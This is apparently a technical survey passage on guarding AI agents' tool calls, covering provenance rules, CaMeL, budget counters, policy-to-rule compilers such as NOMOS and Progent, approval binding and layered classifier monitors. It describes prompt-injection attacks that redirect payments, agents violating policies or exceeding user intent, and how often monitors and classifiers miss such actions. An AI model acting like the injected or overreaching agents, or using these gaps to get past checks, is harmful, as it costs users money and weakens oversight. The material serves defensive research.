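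The tests were synthetic, and the gate received a correct statement of the user's intent for each task, so a real deployment would probably do worse. Another test shows the value of holding unclear calls for the user to decide. When the gate refused any server address it couldn't resolve, only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks were completed. When it asked the user instead, 28 were completed and every attack was still stopped, though the test assumed that users always answer correctly.

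A developer could combine these ideas in a rule that allows payments to recipients the user named, holds payments to those found only in the payment history, and refuses payments to those that appear only in untrusted text. A user with many regular suppliers might prefer to allow payments to known recipients up to a modest amount.

### Tracking origin through a whole task

A provenance rule needs a reliable record of where each value came from. When one model reads both the user's request and the bill, its output doesn't show which of them supplied the account number. The gate can search the request for the number, but that fails if the model has reformatted or inferred it. PACT partly relies on a language model to infer the origin, and on 20 real tools it was right 77.4% of the time.

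CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps the record from the start. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python to carry out the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no tools.
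4. The interpreter labels values with their sources and with who may read them.
5. Before each tool call, rules written as Python functions examine the arguments and their labels, then allow or refuse the call.

For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

```python
bill = read_file("bill-december.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account should be paid?", bill)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("How much is due?", bill)
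send_payment(account, amount)
```

The attacker's line can't add a step to this program, because the privileged model never sees the bill. But the line can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account. The label on `account` shows that the value came from the bill, so a rule can hold the payment.

With this protection, agents complete considerably fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used CaMeL without any rules on arguments, so the whole loss came from separating CaMeL's two models. Strict provenance rules could lower the success rate further.

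One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adjust. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

On a separate benchmark with 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as its user's request. Labels on values don't help if agents drop them when they pass work on. Sending the untrusted values through a separate channel stopped these attacks, but lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2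 points.

Fan and colleagues report that PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL on the three strongest of their five models, with no successful attacks under either. PACT still completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. That low completion rate may be acceptable for an agent that reads strangers' documents and can move large sums. For an agent with only a few high-impact parameters, provenance rules on those parameters are a more practical start.

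CaMeL also checks a rule only when the program reaches the call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that examines the program before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, such as one about the order of calls, the privileged model has to rewrite it.

### Limits on totals

A series of permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 each. Every purchase is within the $100 limit, but together they cost $270. A more accurate check of single purchases wouldn't help, because none of them contains the total. The gate needs a counter:

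spent today + amount of this call ≤ daily limit

For the third purchase the sum is $180 + $90 = $270, so the gate refuses it.

The timing of the check also matters. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The agent finds losses of $210,000, and the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, but the check doesn't run again, and the agent issues a quote. The gate should calculate the total just before the state-changing call, which here is issuing the quote.

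Counters can also fail when several agents share a budget. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents then request 1 more credit each at the same moment. Both checks use the total of 9, so both pass, and the team ends up spending 11 credits.

To prevent this, the gate has to check the total and increase it in a single step. A database can do this with one statement:

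```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET spent = spent + 1
WHERE team = 'travel'
  AND spent + 1 <= daily_limit;
```

If the statement changes a row, the gate has reserved the credit and can send the call; otherwise, it refuses the call. If a reserved purchase fails, the gate has to return the credit, but only after confirming that the purchase did not go through.

When a call needs approval, the same problem can arise over minutes or hours. While a manager considers a held payment, other payments may use up the budget. The gate can reserve the money when it holds the call, or repeat the check after the manager approves. Reserving the money ensures that an approved payment can go ahead, but it may block other work for a payment that the manager then rejects.

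The developer also has to decide what each counter covers. If every agent has its own daily limit, starting a second agent doubles the allowance. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $250 just before midnight and another $250 just after. Counting spending over the past 24 hours prevents this, but the gate then has to store the time of each purchase.

Counters can limit spending, messages and deletions, but they are of little use for limiting how information is used. An assistant allowed to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts can combine them to infer relationships that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues found nothing in the literature they reviewed that limits the combined use of information to what the original task needs.

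### Where to keep the rules

A developer can put a rule in the tool, in the agent program or at a gateway. The choice determines who can change the rule and which calls escape it:

| Place | Who can change the rule | Which calls escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The tool's developer, by releasing a new version | Calls that reach the same data through another tool, such as a shell |
| Agent program | The developer of that agent | Calls from other agents and from ordinary scripts |
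| Gateway | Usually a security or operations team, without changing the agent or the tool | Calls that go straight to the tool or through another gateway |

A rule that must hold for every caller, such as keeping the last few backups, belongs in the tool. The rule about the production bucket suits a gateway, because staff may need to change it when they add or rename a bucket. A provenance rule usually has to go in the agent program, which has the user's words and a record of what the model has read. All the agents should share one spending counter, placed as close as possible to the payment.

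AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent enforcement for actions that pass through the gateway. Both Cedar rules above name one gateway, so they don't apply to calls through a second gateway if somebody connects the backup tool to it. The shop can close these routes by giving the storage password only to the backup tool and setting the tool to accept calls only from the protected gateway.

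## Generating rules from a written policy and verifying them

Many companies already have a written policy for the work they want an agent to do, such as an airline's conditions for changing a booking. A developer can put that document in the agent's prompt, but the agent may not follow it. In one *NOMOS* test, 66.3% of an agent's state-changing calls violated the airline policy in its prompt. A gate can enforce the policy more reliably, but someone first has to turn the document into rules.

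An engineer can write the rules by hand, like the Cedar rules for the production bucket. A language model can also write them, either for each request or once for the whole document. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) generates rules for each request. Four other systems start from a policy document: NOMOS; FORGE (from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*); *VeriGuard* (2025); and a method by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), which writes checking code for each tool. A system that needs an LLM while the agent runs costs more and takes longer, and the LLM can make mistakes.

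| Source of the rules | When someone or something writes them | LLM calls while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | Once for each version of the policy | None |
| Progent | At the start of each task, with updates during it | Yes, to write and update the rules, but not to check calls |
| NOMOS | Once for each version of the policy | None |
| FORGE | Once for each version of the policy | None, unless a rule includes a condition that a model judges |
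| VeriGuard | Once for each version of the policy | Yes, to match the agent's data to the inputs of the rule |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | Once for each version of the policy | None |

The last two rows follow the descriptions in *NOMOS*.

### Rules for a single request

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Progent's model uses that request to write a policy that allows only a search for the email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes a wider policy that also allows the agent to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post on Slack. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes a narrower rule that allows posts only to that name.

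These updates are risky because the model bases them partly on tool results, which may contain a prompt injection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text may lead an update to relax the rules. The current version of Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

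A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this without an LLM. Any update that fails the check needs approval, either from a person or through a setting that a person chose earlier. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. The tests simulated a careless user who approves every policy expansion, so the solver's comparison did not stop any attack. On AgentDojo, most of the protection came from the initial policy, which GPT-4o wrote before reading any untrusted text and which alone reduced attack success to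 2.5%.

### Compiling the document once

NOMOS, which Min-Young Yu, Tony Kim and Jang Won Choi built at the company Corners, translates a policy document into rules in four steps:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools the rule should cover. The compiler repeats this step five times because the model's answers vary.
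3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks every candidate against the tools' schemas, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. It also merges duplicates and drops candidates that did not appear in a majority of the five runs.
4. **Materialize.** Ordinary code writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." In JSON, the resulting rule could look like this:

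```json
{
  "id": "AIR-AUTO-FBD-03",
  "type": "FORBIDDEN",
  "predicate": "cabin_is_basic_economy",
  "tools": ["update_reservation_flights"],
  "clause": "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
}
```

The `predicate` is the condition. People have to list the conditions and write the code that evaluates each one. The list for the three customer-service domains in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations, has 34 entries. The compiler saves people the work of connecting policy sentences to conditions and tools, but it can't express a clause if nobody has supplied its condition.

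When the model could write rules freely, extraction went wrong more often because some candidate rules blocked exactly the cases the policy permitted. In the final version, the model can only complete the phrase "block when", and code determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks the call until its condition holds. As with Cedar, a prohibition lets the call through when a fact is missing, so NOMOS prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

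The gate ignores the agent's claims that the user agreed, and each confirmation from the user covers only one attempt. In one recorded session, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's retry. The agent apologised and passed the conversation to a human instead of asking the user to confirm again. Such blocks will irritate some users, but without them an agent could change the details of a booking between the approved attempt and the retry.

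### Rules that could never work

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that look up a customer's identity, so no customer could have logged in.

The resolve step repairs such a rule by removing the tools that can satisfy its condition:

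tools covered after repair = tools covered before − tools that can satisfy the condition

Code can do this without understanding the policy, because a table prepared with the list of conditions shows which tools satisfy each one. *NOMOS* gives the frequency of this defect and four others among the candidates:

| Defect | Effect if the gate enforced the rule | Airline, of 79 candidates | Retail, of 53 candidates |
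|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy its condition | The agent can never continue | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read | The agent needs permission to look up a flight | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument the tool does not have | The gate blocks the tool permanently | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | The gate blocks the tool permanently | 5 | 0 |
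| The rule covers all tools and code cannot narrow it | The gate may block unrelated calls | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

In one case of a missing argument, the model attached an insurance clause to the tool that changes flights, which does not take the argument the rule depends on. After the checks, the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

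The candidates come from five runs over the same document, so one misunderstood clause can count several times and the percentages are not error rates per sentence. With only two policies, the percentages are also weak evidence of how often a different company would see these defects.

Yu, Kim and Choi tested the need for the checks more directly by freezing another set of candidates and turning off the whole resolve step. The compiler then produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. With all checks on, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could work.

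A stronger model did not remove the need for these checks. When a frontier model extracted the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. Another rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool. The gate would have refused every call if it had not rechecked the rules when it loaded them.

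The checks examine each rule separately, so they miss some problems between rules. For example, if one rule blocks tool A until tool B has run, and another blocks tool B until tool A has run, the agent can call neither tool, even though each rule passes the checks. A developer can look for such loops by drawing an arrow from each blocked tool to the tools it has to wait for.

A missing argument can also make a gate too permissive. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, a prohibition has no effect if the argument it checks is absent. In the Slack tasks, one set of rules let 15 of 105 attacks succeed, all through a rule with this defect. Replacing the faulty condition with a broader one stopped all 15, but it also cut the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because ordinary Slack work often uses links and channels that the agent finds by reading.

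### Replaying rules over recorded sessions

A rule can pass every structural check and still have the wrong meaning. The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

To find such mistakes, NOMOS replays the rules over recorded sessions of the agent working without a gate. For each rule and tool, it counts the calls that the rule would have refused in sessions where the agent completed the task:

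refusal rate = refused calls ÷ all calls to that tool in successful sessions

The payment-request rule refused 47 of 49 calls (95.9%), and the compiler flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The developer could therefore remove the rule from the payment-request tool and keep it on the line-restoring tool.

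The replay needs no LLM or new test cases, so it takes little work to add to any rule system. It does need recordings, and a rarely used tool may have none. For the airline, one of the 16 combinations of rule and tool had no call in a successful session, so the replay could not assess it.

A successful session can also contain a call that broke the policy. In the airline sessions, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs. Most refusals by the confirmation rules happened because the agent had relied on one confirmation for a second change, so a high refusal rate doesn't always mean the rule is wrong.

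A 90% threshold can also miss serious mistakes. The rule about basic economy flights was not flagged, but it is too broad. It blocks passengers from changing only their cabin, which the airline allows. All 15 refusals sampled for this rule were attempts to make that change, and at least four were false blocks. Yu, Kim and Choi made the same mistake in a rule they wrote by hand. A developer with ten rules can read a few refused calls for each one instead of relying on the threshold.

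### Tests, proofs and a second model

FORGE has an LLM translate the policy into Datalog, a language for logical rules over a database of facts. A coverage check then looks for requirements that have no rule, and a faithfulness check looks for rules that the policy doesn't justify. Other analyses can reveal contradictions and redundant rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that the translation carries no formal guarantee, so a developer has to validate the rules before using them.

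*NOMOS* reports that Zwerdling and colleagues test their generated code on examples of permitted and forbidden calls, and have the model rewrite the code until it passes. A language model also generates the examples, so it may misread a clause the same way in the code and in the tests. Zwerdling and colleagues also measured the results with 61 handwritten tests.

VeriGuard also proves that its code meets a contract, a precise statement of what must hold before and after the code runs. If the proof fails, the model gets a counterexample and tries again. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, and can also repair a blocked call and prove that the policy permits the new version. These proofs protect against errors in the code, but not against a contract that expresses the wrong policy. For example, a contract based on the inverted telecom rule would block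 the same legitimate payment requests.

A simpler safeguard is to require every set of rules to accept at least one situation that should be allowed. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) includes this check when compiling device instructions, such as a requirement to confirm that a resident is at home before unlocking a door. The check runs when someone installs the instructions, before the family depends on them, so it could catch a rule that never lets anyone in.

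All of these methods have difficulty with conditions that depend on what people say. *PolicyGuard* (2026) objects that the code from Zwerdling and colleagues has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether the user confirmed a change. It also criticises an earlier version of FORGE for recognising users' statements from lists of keywords, which miss paraphrases. NOMOS has the same weakness, and refused a legitimate request to "add an event" to a calendar because "add" was not on its list of verbs for requesting a change.

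PolicyGuard instead has a language model read the conversation before every state-changing call. Yu, Kim and Choi built their own version and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks. Task success did not differ significantly, but conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with the PolicyGuard version and 21.3 with the gate, and the PolicyGuard version needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. With a smaller local model as the verifier, the agent completed significantly fewer tasks reliably. *Sapien* (2026) uses fixed rules to check the order and arguments of calls, and an LLM to check conditions that can only be expressed in ordinary language. For a high-impact parameter, a developer could let the LLM block or hold a call but never override a fixed prohibition.

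### Results on airline and retail tasks

Yu, Kim and Choi tested the compiled rules on 50 airline tasks, each attempted five times, and 114 retail tasks, each attempted four times. They ran the agent on Gemma-4-26B, an open model that fits on a company's own server. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a gate tested only against its own rules would look perfect.

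The results depend partly on how the confirmation clause is read. A strict reading requires a separate "yes" from the user for each change, while a lenient reading lets one "yes" cover all the changes the agent has just announced.

| Tasks | State-changing calls | Violations, strict reading | Violation rate, strict reading | Violation rate, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
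| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The gate greatly reduces violations under both readings, but the strict reading makes the problem look nearly twice as large on the airline tasks. With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The retail agent made almost as many changes as before, so the lower violation rate on those tasks is not a result of making fewer changes.

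With the gate, the average success rate on the airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although this difference could be due to chance. The probability of success in several attempts at the same task rose by more, and the increase was statistically significant for two, three and four attempts. A forbidden change often makes an airline task fail, so blocking it gives the agent an opportunity to find a permitted solution. On the retail tasks, the average success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

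The remaining violations show that a compiler can omit part of a policy without anyone noticing. In an audit, Yu, Kim and Choi found that their hand-written checker had missed violations of two retail clauses, one about where to send refunds and the other about exchanging an item for itself. When they added these clauses to the checker, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. No compiled rule covered either clause. The compiler had found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 airline policy sections and 8 of the 12 retail ones, so a person should look at every clause that produced no rule.

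FORGE's results show that enforcement can also help stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as agents, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the same airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini lost 1.5. Frontier models need the gate less often, but they still try some forbidden calls. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline attempts, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them.

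### When the request doesn't name the payee

The banking tasks in AgentDojo allow a direct comparison between rules for each request and rules from a document. Yu, Kim and Choi ran Progent's public code and their own gate on these tasks with the same model and attacks. They ran every combination of 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals twice, for 288 attacked runs, and ran each user task three times without an attack.

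| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent let 16 attacks succeed. In 12 of them, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill from a file or to make a payment "like last month". In the other four, the user wanted to refund someone whose account was in the transaction history. None of these requests contains the payee's account number, so a model that sees only the request can't write a rule that limits payments to the right account. The generated policy has to permit the payment tool, so it also accepts the attacker's account number.

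The policy for NOMOS permits payments only to people whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. This provenance rule applies however the user phrases the request, and in the same tasks the gate refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. It also refused the legitimate payment for the bill in the file because that account number appeared nowhere else, so the agent could not finish the task.

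Attacks can cause harm even when the attack success rate is zero. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone in the transaction history. AgentDojo did not count these as successes because the money did not reach the attacker, but the user still lost it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost $41,250 in simulated money. An attacker who became a known payee could exploit the same gap, but these tests did not cover that case.

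The comparison also favours NOMOS because AgentDojo has no written banking policy, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote one, and it contained the rule about payees that Progent lacked. They revised the policy after seeing how it affected runs without attacks, so the 70.8% is not a result on unseen tasks. With only 16 tasks, the difference between 70.8% and 62.5% could easily be due to chance. Progent's own figure of 1.0% is an average over four kinds of application with GPT-4o, so the 5.6% does not contradict it.

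The NOMOS results come from the system's own developers, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They have published the rules and the checker but not the compiler or the gate, so other researchers can inspect the rules but can't repeat the full experiment. The explanation for Progent's failures is more reliable than the exact percentages, because anyone can see that "pay the bill" does not name an account.

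How much a fixed policy reduces task completion depends on the type of work. In the same set of experiments, NOMOS reduced task success in the absence of attacks by 5.0 percentage points on travel tasks, 8.3 on banking, 22.5 on office work and 76.2 on Slack. A company could find the gate acceptable for payments but unusable for messaging.

A developer can combine rules from more than one source. Progent can apply a fixed policy before the one it generates, and a fixed prohibition overrides any permission that the model writes later. The company could compile its general limits from the policy document, review them once, and let the model add narrower rules for each request. In the banking tasks, a fixed rule about payees would probably have stopped many of the 16 attacks that Progent let through. The generated rules could have blocked payments in tasks where the user only asked a question.

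## Putting the checks in order

Deployment rules, whoever wrote them, are only as reliable as the arguments they receive. A rule that limits deletions to one folder gives the wrong answer if the path it reads still contains a link to another folder. The checks therefore have to run in an order that lets each one rely on the results of those before it. For a high-impact tool call, a sound order is:

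1. Strict mode restricts the arguments as the model generates them. It has to come first because it acts before a finished call exists, and it saves the retries that malformed calls would cause.
2. Schema validation checks the finished call against the full schema. It comes before any code that uses the values, because that code may misread a missing field or a number sent as text.
3. The gate resolves the arguments to their canonical form. It needs valid types to do this, and the rules need the resolved values.
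4. Deployment rules allow, refuse or hold the resolved call. They come before human approval so that nobody spends time on a call that the rules forbid anyway.
5. A person approves or rejects the calls that the rules hold. People tire of prompts, so this step comes after everything that code can settle.
6. The tool runs in a sandbox, with credentials that cover only this job. These limits apply to what the program actually does, including anything the earlier checks misjudged.
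7. The log records the result. The gate should also record its decision before the tool runs, because otherwise a crash during the call could leave no trace of it.

### One call through all the layers

Suppose that in 2026 an employee of an online shop tells an agent to delete last year's exports. The model calls `delete_folder` with one argument:

```json
{ "path": "exports/last-year" }
```

The name `last-year` is a link that the staff update every January. It currently points to the folder for 2025.

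| Layer | What it has to work with | What happens to this call |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | The schema and the text generated so far | The model produces one string called `path` |
| Schema validation | The finished arguments | The string has a permitted length and permitted characters |
| Canonical form | The folders and links on the disk | The path resolves to `/srv/shop/exports/2025` |
| Deployment rules | The resolved path, the employee's role and the folder's size | The folder is in a permitted place, but the rules hold any deletion over 1 GB, and this one is 12 GB |
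| Human approval | The resolved path and a summary of the contents | The employee approves |
| Sandbox and credentials | The program's requests to the operating system | The program deletes the folder, and could not have deleted anything outside `exports` |
| Log | The results of all the other layers | It stores both forms of the path, the rule, the approver and the outcome |

If the staff had forgotten to update the link, it would still point to the 2024 folder. That folder is also in a permitted place, so the path checks would give the same results. The employee could notice the mistake only if the approval request showed the resolved path, not just `last-year`.

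### How AWS arranges its layers

AWS publishes a similar arrangement for agents that run on its services. It starts with strict mode, then adds a JSON Schema check in the code that runs the tool, and then Cedar rules at the gateway for limits such as a maximum amount. A separate service checks logical relations between arguments, such as the order of two dates. Limits on time, memory and the number of parallel calls contain the damage from calls that still go wrong.

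The checks run in a different order from that list. A call passes through the gateway before it reaches the tool's code, so the Cedar rules run before the schema check, when a required argument may still be missing, as with the production bucket. A developer can reduce this risk by also checking the arguments against the schema in the agent program.

The list has no step for converting arguments to canonical form or for human approval. An amount or a date may need neither, but a developer who follows the list for a file tool has to add a step that resolves paths.

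### Checking, showing and running the same call

The layers protect the user only if the gate checks, the person approves and the tool runs the same call. European payment rules contain a similar condition. The code that confirms a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee that the payer saw, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents. Their gateway works as follows:

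1. It converts the call to canonical form, stores it and computes a hash of it.
2. It builds the approval request, or card, from the stored call. The agent's own description appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a message that depends on the hash.
4. The gateway runs the stored call and marks the approval as used. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the gateway refuses it.

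Software for running agents often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten such products and could test eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and the other four allowed the call to change between approval and execution. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier state of the run could also make a call run twice on one approval. A careful developer who knows about these gaps can close several of them.

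Published security advisories describe similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 advisories about approvals and policies in products that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did more than the approval named. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a link. These numbers don't show how common the faults are, because the study selected only advisories of this kind.

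In another 2026 case, Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce an operator's configured restriction at execution, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Elad Meged, who found the fault, recommends checking again at the point of use.

A gate can meet the condition by making one unchangeable copy of the call and using it for every later step:

```python
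def process(raw_call, request):
    try:
        call = freeze(canonicalize(validate(raw_call)))
        decision = apply_rules(call, request)
        if decision == "hold" and ask_person(make_card(call)):
            decision = apply_rules(call, request, approved=True)
        log_decision(call, decision)
    except Exception:
        decision = "refuse"
    if decision != "allow":
        return refusal(decision)
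    return run_in_sandbox(call)
```

The rules run again after approval because the facts may have changed in the meantime, and a file tool still needs its folder handle.

Some agents can't run a stored call because they act through a web page, which may change the form the agent submits. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) handles this by recording the approved recipient and amount, then comparing them with the values in the outgoing request. *Mind the Gap* (2025) instead proposes merging tools that an agent normally calls in sequence, such as one that checks something and one that acts on the result, so that the agent can't do anything else between the check and the action.

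Each approval should also work only once. In *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' calls, an approval covers only one attempt, even if the tool fails. The user therefore has to approve a retry even after a harmless failure, but a payment tool that reports an error may already have sent the money.

### When layers add up

Two checks on a call help much more than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each check misses 10% of dangerous calls. If their misses are independent, 1% get through both (0.10 × 0.10). If both checks miss the same calls because they rely on the same faulty parser, 10% get through and the second check only adds delay.

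In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a gate should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
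| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two models shared far more misses than they would have if their errors were independent, perhaps partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge. Adding the fixed patterns to one model worked much better than adding a second model, even though the patterns were slightly less accurate on their own.

Yang did not establish that the patterns and the models fail independently, or test them against an attacker who adapts to the checks. Even if their misses are independent, adding a weak check helps little. On a set of cases mostly outside the area the patterns were written for, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so adding them to a model would only roughly halve the model's misses.

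Improving one layer doesn't always improve the whole system. Adding a set of patterns reduced the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but a group of three models had already caught all the additional actions that were relevant to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful prompts, likewise concludes that developers have to measure the layers together.

The figures also depend on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. One of Yang's models, which made many referrals, missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. In a deployment, the actual miss rate depends on how well people review the actions the gate holds.

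Developers can choose layers that fail for different reasons. A sandbox, for example, works well with a command gate because it doesn't parse the command.

### Which layers may be models

Schema validation, conversion to canonical form, deployment rules and the sandbox should be ordinary code. Questions such as whether a number is below a limit or where a path leads have definite answers, which code can compute the same way every time. A model is more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a value fits the user's request.

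Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of check on tool arguments in *Gecko*, a simulated environment where an agent can try out calls before it uses the real tools. Rule-based code first checks the form of the arguments, then a helper model looks for values that have the right form but the wrong meaning. For example, a tool for share prices may expect the symbol AAPL but receive "Apple Inc.", which is also a valid string.

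The rules caught all the errors of form. The helper model caught 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on which of three models was used, and rejected none of the correct arguments. This may be partly because it was prompted to accept an argument when unsure. A gate for high-impact parameters should instead hold the call when the model is unsure, which would probably catch more errors but also block some correct calls.

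Claude Code's auto mode also applies fixed rules before it uses a model to check a call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the mode first allows tools that only read, calls that match the user's narrow permissions, and edits inside the project. A classifier model judges the rest. In this mode, Claude Code ignores permissions broad enough to allow any code to run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

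The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tools. This makes it harder for the agent to argue for a bad call and keeps most injected text away from the classifier. However, the classifier can't always tell where a value in a call came from. If a call names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

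In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though 52 cases give only a rough estimate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In a later exercise with outside testers, attacks misled the classifier in 12% of cases at first and in 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

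As with rules from a written policy, a model may therefore block or hold a call but never override a prohibition. It can also release some of the less serious calls that would otherwise go to a person. Anthropic still recommends that users review important changes to production systems.

How well a model screens tool calls depends as much on what it reads as on which model it is. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models approve or reject calls. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read only the agent's description of the call, and 98% when they read a card built from the call itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless calls, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

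### Which calls deserve a person's approval

A call should require a person's approval if its effects would be hard to undo and the person knows something that the gate can't look up. Deleting a large folder, paying a new recipient and publishing a document often meet both conditions. If nobody should ever approve a call, the gate should refuse it outright. If a user can easily undo a call, the agent can usually make it without asking and offer a way to reverse it.

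Asking users to approve too many calls makes each approval a weaker check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one prompt during a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

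Anthropic used these results to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But smaller and older studies had similar results. In the 16-person user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research that found few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

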